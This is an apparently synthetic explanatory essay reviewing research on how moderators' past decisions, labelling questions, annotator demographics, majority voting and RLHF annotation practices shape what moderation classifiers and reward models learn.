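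Many of the inoffensive removed comments had broken other rules. One, in a subreddit about the game Minecraft, directed readers to an Instagram account for technical help. Others are harder to explain, such as a comment in a Halo subreddit from someone disappointed with a Halo games console. Ye and colleagues suggest that moderators may have removed it because it criticised a product the community supports, and they attribute some of the other errors to moderators' mistakes and biases. Some removals may also look like errors only because the context is missing, since a moderator who removes a whole conversation removes its harmless comments too. With labels like these, their best classifier for English scored a removed comment higher than a surviving one only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

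Engineers can avoid part of the problem by using approvals. A moderator who approves a comment has at least seen it, and the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied contain approvals as well as removals. But a comment usually needs approval because something flagged it. Ye and colleagues cite earlier research finding that approved comments share many traits with removed ones, including insults, so training data drawn only from these two groups would contain few ordinary comments. A better remedy would be for moderators to judge a random sample of comments, flagged or not.

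### Extracting the criteria from a classifier

Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, developed a way to find which words and phrases lead a classifier to predict removal. They used the same removed comments as Park and colleagues, and added comments from Reddit's archives so that removals made up half of the data for each subreddit.

An ordinary classifier gives a whole comment one score. Kim and colleagues' version cuts the comment at random into two pieces, a run of consecutive words and everything else. For example, it might cut "You asked a stupid question" into "a stupid" and "You asked … question". It scores each piece without access to the other, then adds the scores:

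P(removed) = sigmoid(score of piece 1 + score of piece 2)

Training adjusts the fragments' scores until their total predicts whether the whole comment was removed. Because the classifier learns to score fragments of every length, the researchers can then give it a phrase on its own and get a probability of removal. They did this for tens of thousands of phrases, each up to nine words long, with a separate classifier for each of 60 subreddits. The resulting table shows how strongly each phrase predicts removal in each community.

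Some entries match written rules. In r/fantasyfootball, which bans separate threads about a user's own team, phrases such as "should I use" had high scores. Others are less predictable. In r/Games, the names of some games and companies had high scores. The researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies. They assume that the moderators thought such comments added nothing to the discussion. A model trained on those removals could end up removing criticism of game companies, although common rules about civility and low-quality comments don't obviously call for that.

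The table is a reasonable summary of what the classifiers learned. The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged comments that moderators had really removed) with recall (the share of removed comments that the classifier flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier would score 1. An ordinary classifier given whole comments scored 0.81, and the two-piece version scored 0.80. A version that averaged the scores of three-word fragments scored 0.69, so short phrases contain much of the signal but not all of it.

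The table is a less reliable guide to what moderators wanted, because the removed comments came from eleven months and the archive comments from only two, October and November 2016. A topic that was in the news outside those two months could score high because of its date. This might have contributed to the score of 0.96 for "Russian" in r/politics, which the researchers attributed to users accusing each other of being Russian spies.

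### Fifty harmless comments about moderators

The word "mod", short for moderator, scored 0.68 on average and above 0.9 in 12 subreddits. To test whether the classifiers were reacting to complaints or to the word itself, Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that contained "mod" without blaming or criticising anyone. Sixteen of the 60 classifiers predicted removal for all 50.

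These 16 classifiers seem to have learned to treat the subject of moderators as grounds for removal. This looks like a latent preference, because the comments were harmless, nobody had specified that all talk of moderators should be removed, and a platform that removed comments based on these scores would suppress it. Calling it a preference for protecting moderators would be misleading, since a classifier with that preference would flag complaints and leave neutral remarks alone, and these flagged every neutral remark they were given. In practice, removing all talk of moderators would still shield them from scrutiny.

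Kim and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Reddit users may mention moderators sarcastically so often that the classifiers treat any mention as a veiled complaint. Or the chatbots' comments may have sounded so unnatural that the classifiers flagged them for their style. The researchers could test the second explanation by having the same chatbots write 50 comments about another topic, such as neighbours. If the 16 classifiers flagged those too, the word "mod" would explain little of the original result.

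The researchers also checked real comments and found that in 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments containing "mod". This makes the style explanation less likely, but the 90% figure overstates how strict those moderators were, because half of all comments in the data had been removed. On Reddit, moderators remove only about 5% of comments, according to Kim and colleagues. Moving from a removal rate of 50% to 5% divides the odds of removal by 19, so a 90% rate in the data (odds of 9 to 1) corresponds to about 32% on Reddit (odds of 9 to 19), which is more than six times the usual rate.

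Part of the tendency therefore comes from the engineers' choices. With balanced data and a cut-off of 0.5, a classifier predicts removal for every comment whose risk of removal is above average, even if only moderately. Balancing is standard practice, and Park and colleagues did it too, but they had people check the flagged comments.

Even a removal rate of 32% doesn't show why the moderators acted. They may dislike criticism or want to keep discussions on topic. Or users may mention moderators mostly in conversations that the moderators are already clearing. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare praise, complaints and neutral questions about moderators in conversations that moderators otherwise left alone.

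Training on many communities at once would probably weaken the tendency without removing it. Kim and colleagues trained one classifier on data from 60 subreddits without telling it which subreddit each comment came from. Its F1 fell to 0.73, presumably because it had averaged over communities with different rules. Averaging might remove a quirk of r/Games, but a bias against comments about moderators might remain, because earlier studies found that moderators in most subreddits often remove criticism of themselves.

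### Written rules or past decisions

A platform could try to avoid copying moderators' habits by having a language model apply the written rules. Reddit has begun to do this. Android Authority (2026) reports that a tool called Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post matches the intent of a subreddit's rule, and that Reddit tested it in over 700 communities. Moderators choose whether the tool flags suspected violations for review or removes them automatically.

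Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared rules with past decisions on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its posts and the labels its moderation service attaches to them. They collected four sets of 1,000 posts:

- random posts
- posts that the service had labelled as harmful
- unlabelled posts that most resembled the labelled ones
- posts from verified organisations, which were likely to be safe

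Two of the researchers judged every post by Bluesky's categories, and a third settled disagreements. They considered 35% of the unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones unsafe, so a missing label on Bluesky is no more reliable as a sign that a post is acceptable than a missing removal on Reddit.

The researchers then had several models judge the same posts. The prompt contained either Bluesky's written policy, with its principles and detailed rules, or a set of past decisions, with ten typical examples of each kind of harmful post and ten safe posts. On the random posts, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. It flagged no safe posts but found only 12% of the unsafe ones.

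The gap between 0.60 and 0.59 is not meaningful, because fewer than 3% of the random posts were unsafe and one extra false alarm would account for it. The policy cost less to use than the examples, which made Gemini's prompts much longer and nearly tripled the cost. The study also gave past decisions an advantage they lack in ordinary training. Its safe examples came from the verified organisations, so the prompt never included an overlooked violation labelled as safe.

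PluRule is a harder test, with 13,371 pairs of comments from 1,989 subreddits. In each pair, a moderator had replied to one comment to say that it broke a rule, and no moderator had acted on the other. The model is given the community's rules and must pick the broken one or answer that no rule was broken. Always answering that no rule was broken scores 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, scored about 58%. It got 69% right for civility rules but only 43% for rules against low-effort comments. For the Santa Monica comment, it chose the rule about respecting other users, while the moderator had cited the one about paid shills.

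Some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes by the moderators. Park and colleagues estimated that 6% of the comments that nobody acted on in 2016–17 were violations. At that rate, a perfect judge would lose about 3 points on PluRule for correctly flagging them. The loss could be larger, because when Kachwala and colleagues chose comments that nobody had acted on, they preferred unpopular ones from the same discussions.

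*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026) added past decisions to this test. It used two models, Jev and Laya, which return a choice and a probability instead of writing text. With only the rules, Jev chose correctly for 52.7% of comments in the six largest communities. Adding the five most similar past decisions from the same subreddit raised this to 65.1%. On PluRule's official test set, which includes many communities with few past cases, Jev's accuracy rose from 48.4% to 53.6%. Laya gained 1.4 points on the test set and lost 1.4 in the large communities, so the benefit depends on whether a model can use precedents.

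The results of these studies seem to conflict until one looks at who supplied the correct answers.

| Test | Source of the correct answers | Written rules | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Reddit (F1) | Moderators' removals | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Majumdar and colleagues, random Bluesky posts (F1) | The researchers' own judgements | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Mazzoni and Failla, six large subreddits (accuracy) | Moderators' replies | 52.7% | 65.1% (with rules) |
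| Mazzoni and Failla, PluRule test set (accuracy) | Moderators' replies | 48.4% | 53.6% (with rules) |

Past decisions helped when the test rewarded agreement with moderators, but made no difference when the researchers judged the posts themselves. This is consistent with past decisions teaching a model both what the rules mean and how particular moderators behave, since only a test based on moderators' decisions rewards knowing how they behave. It isn't proof, because the studies also differ in their platforms and models. Kim and colleagues, for instance, compared a classifier trained on removals with a version of ChatGPT that was given only the rules. Reddit's interface supplies only a community's current rules, so ChatGPT was probably applying later rules to comments from 2016 and 2017.

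Past decisions help a platform predict what its moderators will do, but correcting their habits requires another standard. Mazzoni and Failla warn that precedents may reproduce old inconsistencies and biases. *Asking for It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2026) trained models on past decisions while also giving them the community's full rules. The models worked well on communities and rules that were not in their training data, which suggests that they had learned something about applying rules as well as the habits of particular moderators.

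### The objection that governing is more than applying rules

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object to treating moderation as just applying written rules. Moderators learn what their community wants by discussing hard cases, hearing appeals and revising the rules as the community changes. If a model takes over the routine decisions, moderators may lose that knowledge. They may also start to word their rules so that the model interprets them correctly, which would make the community's norms depend partly on what the model can handle. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should assist human decisions but not replace them, because a model can't take responsibility for a removal.

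Their paper presents an argument but no experiment, though other findings support parts of it. In Kim and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT did no better with a subreddit's full rules than with only the subreddit's name, which suggests that the rules left out much of what moderators went by. Alipour and colleagues found that language models did worse on disputed cases, which moderators had to work out among themselves, than on undisputed ones.

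The objection also applies to learning from removals. A record of removals keeps only the outcome of a discussion. When Alipour and colleagues tested language models, they treated the last action in each case as the correct answer, which is sensible for a benchmark. But a model trained that way would learn nothing from the earlier disagreement. A model trained on the whole sequence of decisions could at least give divided cases a middling score and send them to a person.

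Neumann and colleagues' argument is weaker when applied to the moderation that communities actually have. Moderators in 2016–17 left about 95% of violating comments in place, and deliberation can't help with a comment that no moderator reads. A model that flags comments for review could bring more violations to moderators' attention while leaving the decisions to them.

Automatic removal, like hospital coding tools, would change the records that later models learn from. Alipour and colleagues discarded every action logged after 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, because they worried about such effects.

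## How the question put to labellers changes the judgement a model learns

A platform that doesn't want its model to copy its moderators' removals can pay annotators to label a new sample of comments, including ones no moderator read. But it still has to decide what to ask the annotators, whom to hire and how to combine their answers. Any of these choices can make the model stricter or more lenient, or change whose comments it flags.

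### Descriptions that become verdicts

A descriptive label records whether something has a feature, for example whether a comment contains an insult. A normative label records whether it breaks a rule, such as a forum's ban on insults. Under such a ban, the descriptive label seems to determine the normative one, so engineers can collect descriptive labels and have software apply the rule. Descriptive labels are often available from an earlier project, and one set can serve forums with different rules.

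*Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) describes a dataset with this kind of history. Workers in the Wikipedia Detox project rated 100,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The form defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that was somewhat likely to make the rater leave the discussion. It didn't mention any rule or ask whether to remove the comment. The project contributed to Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, and by 2017 the New York Times was using Perspective to moderate comments on its website.

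### Dress codes, school meals, dogs and comments

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this shortcut gives the same verdicts as asking people directly. They wrote four simple codes, each banning anything with at least one of three features, and gathered 2,000 photos or comments for each.

| Code | Banned features | Extra violations with descriptive labels |
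|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress code | High skin exposure; text or pictures on clothes; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Online forum | Negative remarks about race, gender, religion and the like; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

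For each code, the researchers recruited separate groups on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. People in the descriptive group said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. If a person ticked any feature, the researchers counted a violation. People in the normative group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group judged each item, and 3,373 people took part in the whole study.

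The descriptive group found more violations under all four codes. A skirt that ends above the knee may seem short to someone describing it but acceptable to someone deciding whether its wearer broke the dress code. For meals, the two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 37.8% of the photos, and on 63.3% of the contested photos, which the researchers defined as those with at least 20% disagreement within the descriptive group.

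The result is weakest for comments, the setting closest to content moderation. Only 3.5% of comments got significantly different verdicts, and chance could produce about that many at the usual 5% threshold. The evidence for comments comes from the average gap across all 2,000 of them. The researchers also picked items in which a banned feature was arguably present, so the average gap would probably be smaller in a random sample.

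### How much harsher the models became

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them on new items, treating the normative group's verdicts as correct. Under all four codes, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often flagged items that the normative group had allowed. Using the descriptive labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

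On the forum comments, normative labels improved a small model's accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. But results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

The models could differ more than the labels did. The model trained on descriptive labels predicted more violations than the one trained on normative labels, by 13.5% for comments that mentioned men and 14.6% for those that mentioned women, although the labels had differed by less than 8 points. A cut-off can widen the gap in this way. If 55% of the descriptive group find a comment obscene and 45% of the normative group say it breaks the rule, the labels differ by 10 points, but a model that flags anything above 50% will flag the comment if trained on the descriptive labels and pass it if trained on the normative ones.

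A forum using the first model would remove comments that people who had read the forum's rules would mostly leave up. This strictness is a latent preference because nobody asked for it.

### Is it the question or careless labellers?

Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap between the two groups' labels. People in the normative group knew what the judgement was for, so the researchers gave a third group that context without the rule, for example by mentioning that the clothes might be for an office or school. This group's labels still differed from the normative group's. Asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it made no significant difference, nor did the order in which people gave the verdict and the features. The gap also remained after the researchers adjusted for age and gender, which they knew for some participants.

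Carelessness is harder to rule out. The researchers hired only workers with approval ratings above 98% and rejected work that failed attention checks, but random slips could still make the descriptive group look harsher because its members answered three questions per item. If labellers wrongly ticked "yes" on 5% of questions, someone asked only whether a harmless item broke the rule would report a false violation 5% of the time, while someone asked three questions would tick at least one feature 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). That 9-point gap is larger than the one the researchers found for clothes or comments.

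Two findings count against the explanation that the gap comes only from adding up three answers. The descriptive group reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often, but this could also be because someone who has just decided that a meal is allowed has a reason to tick "no" for every feature. The groups also tended to differ more on contested items than on clear ones, which suggests that they drew the line in different places. A cleaner test would use rules with a single banned feature, so that both groups answered one question.

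The question probably explains much of the large gap for meals and dogs, but this is less certain for the small gap for comments. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, whereas a wrong description is only a factual error. In the MIT News article *Study*, Zewe quotes Balagopalan as saying that the team did not explicitly test why the difference arises.

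### The case for descriptive labels

A platform might accept some harshness in return for labels that are consistent and easy to check. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, offer the best evidence on consistency, though they use "descriptive" for labels that express the annotator's personal opinion. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, which all labelled the same 200 tweets. One group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. Another said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

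On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the group with guidelines scored 0.78, the personal-opinion group 0.20 and the group with the short definition 0.15. The guidelines and short-definition groups answered the same question, but only the guidelines group agreed closely, so the guidelines must have made the difference. A platform could give equally detailed guidelines to people who decide whether a comment breaks its rules, so this experiment doesn't favour descriptive labels over normative ones.

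The argument about checking is stronger. If a school stops banning printed T-shirts, it can drop that feature and recalculate every verdict without hiring anyone. An auditor can also see which feature led to a flag. Normative labels can preserve some of this information if labellers give their reasons, as they did for Balagopalan and colleagues. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers record which guideline supports each label, because most projects don't keep that information.

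An auditor could confirm that every feature was present in an item and still not notice that people applying the rule would have let it pass. To find that out, the platform needs at least a small test set of normative labels, for which people judge whether each item breaks the rule. Its own staff would be better judges than Mechanical Turk workers, who may be lenient in ways the platform doesn't want.

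### Whose reactions a model learns

Even when the question stays the same, a model's judgements depend on who answers it. Binns and colleagues tested this with the Wikipedia ratings. Men had supplied 56% of those ratings and women 29%. They trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on an equal mix. The classifiers trained on men's ratings found 46% of the comments that men considered toxic, but only 42% of those that women considered toxic. The classifiers trained on women's ratings found 47% of the comments that men considered toxic and 43% of those that women considered toxic.

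Changing whose judgement the classifier had to match made a difference of four points, compared with one point for changing who trained it. The larger difference may be because the women agreed with one another less than the men did, which makes their collective verdict harder to predict. In the figures Binns and colleagues report, the classifiers missed more of what women found toxic than of what men found toxic, and false alarm rates were similar for both. This conflicts with their description of the classifiers as more likely to flag comments that women found acceptable. The researchers chose gender as a convenient example and warned against general conclusions about men and women.

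Dialect had a much larger effect in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. Sap and colleagues examined two widely used sets of labelled tweets and found that annotators more often marked a tweet as offensive or abusive if it contained words typical of African American English.

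Among tweets that annotators had considered inoffensive, a classifier trained on one of these sets flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in English typical of white users. This may be partly because researchers had collected the tweets by searching Twitter for terms from a hate-speech database, so the set probably contained little everyday African American English from which the classifier could learn harmless uses of those terms.

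Sap and colleagues then tested whether information about dialect would change the labels. They gave 1,351 tweets to separate groups of workers and asked whether each tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. One group saw software's estimate of each tweet's dialect. Another was asked to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

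| Information given to workers | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only the prompt about race significantly reduced ratings of personal offence. Three-quarters of the workers who gave their race were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But careless reading can't easily explain why the same workers gave quite different answers to the two questions about the same tweets.

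*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of labellers affects a language model. The study collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the group a post was about and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, but on posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members recognised.

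The researchers trained copies of one Llama model on different sets of these labels and tested each copy against members' judgements. Training on outsiders' labels gave 72.3% accuracy and training on members' labels gave 75.2%, a difference of about 19 of the 669 test posts. Training on a majority vote of both groups gave 74.9%, so merging the votes did almost no harm here. But half of these labellers belonged to the group that the post was about, which is rare in ordinary projects.

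### What a majority vote discards

Most projects reduce several people's answers to one label by majority vote. If 30% of readers consider a post hateful, a randomly chosen reader will call it hateful 30% of the time. A majority of three random readers will do so 22% of the time, and a majority of eleven only 8%. Hiring more labellers per post therefore removes more of the minority's view from the training data. If engineers train on the individual answers instead, the model can learn that 30% of readers consider the post hateful. The platform can then decide whether to remove such posts, a choice that majority voting would have settled before training.

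In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied a dataset in which three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The labellers disagreed on nearly half the posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all three saw some harm but disagreed about whether it was hate speech.

Annotators also highlighted the words behind their decisions. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Carelessness therefore doesn't explain these disputes well. The researchers couldn't tell whether culture or individual taste was responsible, because they had only three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds.

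A model trained on the majority labels was about 80% accurate on undisputed posts and 58% on disputed ones. When it made mistakes on the boundary between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was still 71%. Training on the proportions of votes lowered that confidence to 65%, and modelling each annotator separately lowered it to 50%, but neither method made the model significantly more accurate on boundary posts. If accuracy here means agreement with the majority, a model that learned a minority's view well would still score badly on this test. The lower confidence is still useful because a platform could send uncertain cases to a person.

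### Moderation models in 2025 and 2026

Perspective is being retired, and many platforms now give a language model their policy in a prompt. The question is now set in the prompt instead of the annotator's form, and its wording still matters. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only the names and short descriptions of Bluesky's harm categories, the models flagged far more random posts than the human judges did. Adding detailed rules, including exceptions, roughly halved the number of flags. This resembles the difference between descriptive and normative labels, but the longer prompt also contained more information, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the question.

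People in Balagopalan and colleagues' study changed their answers when the question changed, but language models often don't when they should. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four models to judge the same texts by separate criteria, such as whether the wording was offensive, whether the author intended harm and whether the text gave usable instructions for causing it. The models often flagged mild, joking or quoted words as offensive, although the criterion's definition excluded them. They also often gave the same verdict for intent and instructions when the correct verdicts differed. The correct verdicts came from another language model's scores, which the researchers checked against human judgements on a sample.

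Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, raise a problem similar to the one Sap and colleagues found with dialect. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by members of the affected communities. All the systems did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. One, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. Its developers had built it mainly to detect harmful requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang counted its "harmful request" answer as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. WildGuard's result therefore also shows what can happen when a platform uses a model's answer to one question as the answer to another.

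Better instructions helped only some of the systems. Instructing Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed raised its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64. But it also lowered the model's harm scores for derogatory posts, so the model became more lenient without getting better at distinguishing reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. The general models in this audit, such as GPT-4o, are several generations old.

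More capable models may not solve this for everyone. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five systems in eleven languages on hateful statements and harmless ones that looked similar. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling them apart. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew.

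Language models now also replace the annotators who label training data. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech in TikTok comments about immigration, some on people's labels and others on a language model's. The language model flagged comments about border control too readily, and the classifiers trained on its labels did the same. Border control comments made up a share of these classifiers' false alarms four to five times as large as their share of the test set, compared with 2.4 times for the classifier trained on people's labels. The test set contained only about eleven such comments, and leaving them out barely changed the overall scores.

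## What reward models learn from paid comparisons

Chatbot developers can rarely write down what makes one answer better than another, so they pay people to compare answers and train a reward model on the choices. As with moderation labels, the result depends on whom the developer hires, what those people are asked, and which answers they see.

### From a contract to a reward model

Many developers buy comparisons from specialist suppliers. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, that runs for six weeks. The developer and the supplier first agree on detailed written instructions, including how to handle awkward cases. The supplier then delivers comparisons in weekly batches. The developer expects to throw out more of the early batches, while both sides are still settling what they want. It hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

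The supplier finds the annotators. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, employees with evening side jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees. 科技迷M's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows one of them, a former content marketer who goes by Katya. A supplier called Mercor interviewed her using an AI interviewer and required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Her managers called the developer "the client" and never told her whose model she was training. They paused her first project two days after she started and then cancelled it. On the next one, she rated chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. She was inducted on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep.

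Annotators or members of the public may write the prompts. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. The answers usually come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models tend to answer differently and comparisons of another model's answers are less useful.

The annotator typically compares two answers by marking a point on a scale. An early Anthropic project used eight points, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Before training, engineers kept only which answer won from each mark, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

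A large dataset can come from few people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's early public dataset, made by 115 annotators, or about 1,470 each on average. Each prompt had only one annotator.

Pay varies widely. Zhang and colleagues paid their annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Other projects pay a flat fee per item, which *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns can reward speed over accuracy. At $1 a comparison, an annotator who spends two minutes on each instead of four earns $30 an hour instead of $15. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on American data workers, covers low wages, unpaid training, unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure. Hurried annotators may well rely more on what they can see at a glance, such as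 length or headings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that strain could shift annotators' choices, but acknowledges that most public evidence about strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than compare answers.

Developers check annotators' work with attention tests, audits and questions with known answers. They also measure how often annotators agree, and projects often drop or give less weight to items with a lot of disagreement. Agreement checks can catch a careless annotator but not a habit that annotators share. Dropping disputed items also keeps the reward model from learning which questions divide people.

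Finally, engineers fit the reward model to the choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, and train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human comparisons along with the methods used to collect them. Some of the most detailed public accounts of how laboratories chose and instructed annotators therefore date from 2022. Companies also use comparisons made by AI, in unknown proportions.

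### Whose judgement the annotators provide

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares two of those accounts. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They answered annotators' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". They chose annotators for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement.

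OpenAI treated an annotator whose taste differed from the researchers' as a source of error, while Anthropic treated the difference as information. This affects what counts as a latent preference. If OpenAI's researchers wanted cautious answers and selected annotators who agreed, a reward model that favours caution works as intended, whereas the same tendency would be a latent preference at Anthropic if its annotators happened to like caution.

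Instructions often leave the annotator's role unclear. OpenAI told annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator might apply company policy, another the standards of their community, and a third their own opinion. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why agreement between annotators is often low. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" alone can mean informative, comforting or practical. An annotator who always uses the same meaning will pass every consistency test, even if the developer meant something else.

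### One greeting, three scores

An annotator may also have no opinion to record. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They apply this research to annotation and distinguish four kinds of response:

- A *non-attitude* comes from someone who has no opinion but has to answer anyway.
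- A *constructed preference* is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may differ next time.
- A *measurement artefact* comes from the process, for example when an annotator misunderstands the task.
- A *genuine preference* tends to stay the same over time and across different wordings, and predicts what the person does.

The researchers looked for contradictions in two datasets of scores on a 100-point scale: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which people scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers counted a contradiction when the same annotator gave two very similar items scores at least 15 points apart.

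In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) contained contradictions. The median annotator contradicted themselves on 56% of their pairs. Both figures could be right if a few annotators with many pairs were unusually consistent.

Forty-four of the contradictions involved an identical prompt and answer. For example, one annotator saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

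These proportions apply only to contradictions, not to annotations in general. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers treated a contradiction as a non-attitude when the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, as with a greeting. The quality of the other answers may better explain the greeting's scores. PRISM's annotators saw several answers to each prompt, so the same greeting might have earned 100 next to poor answers and 10 next to good ones.

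PluriHarms examined seven pairs of prompts, three of which the researchers judged equivalent in meaning. For these three, 71% of annotators' paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. The 36% contradiction rate reported for all seven pairs is less informative, because more than half of those scores came from pairs in which the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other.

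The more consistent half of the annotators were stricter, rating prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Excluding the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

The paper's abstract describes the shift of over 13 points as the effect of leaving those annotators out, but in the detailed results it is the difference between the two halves. Removing one of two equal halves would move the average by only half as much, about 6.6 points. Part of the difference may also come from how people use the scale. Someone who rates every alarming prompt 100 is always consistent and also looks strict, so filtering for consistency could select people with blunt views over people who make finer distinctions.

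The researchers report that contradictions persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain them. Traits such as age and ideology barely predicted which annotators would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't easily screen them out when hiring.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how common these problems are in companies' data, or whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They used PRISM and PluriHarms because widely used datasets rarely ask the same person to judge the same thing twice. Both datasets consist of scores, but reward models usually learn from comparisons, and drifting standards may affect comparisons less than scores.

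When annotators have no opinion and choose at random, they only weaken the signal. They do more harm if they choose by a visible feature, such as bullet points. Suppose annotators compare answers with bullet points to answers without them, and the two kinds are equally good on average. The annotators judge by quality in 80% of comparisons and have no opinion in the other 20%. If they choose at random when they have no opinion, bulleted answers win 50% of all comparisons. If they always choose the bulleted answer when they have no opinion, bulleted answers win 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60%, and the reward model learns to favour bullet points.

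### How the interface changes a choice

Even people with a clear preference may express it differently depending on what the interface asks and shows. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with their simulated vehicle, which loses one point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. All participants learned these values before comparing stretches of route.

People with the same values can apply them differently when they compare two stretches of play. They may prefer the one that has earned more points so far, or the one that shows better decisions, such as heading straight for the goal instead of collecting a nearby coin. A program that learns from their choices has to assume one of these rules. Researchers have tried to lead people towards the assumed rule by displaying the relevant number for each stretch, by training people to use the rule, or by changing only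 the question.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards counting points | Shift towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then comparing routes in a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, but small | Not significant |

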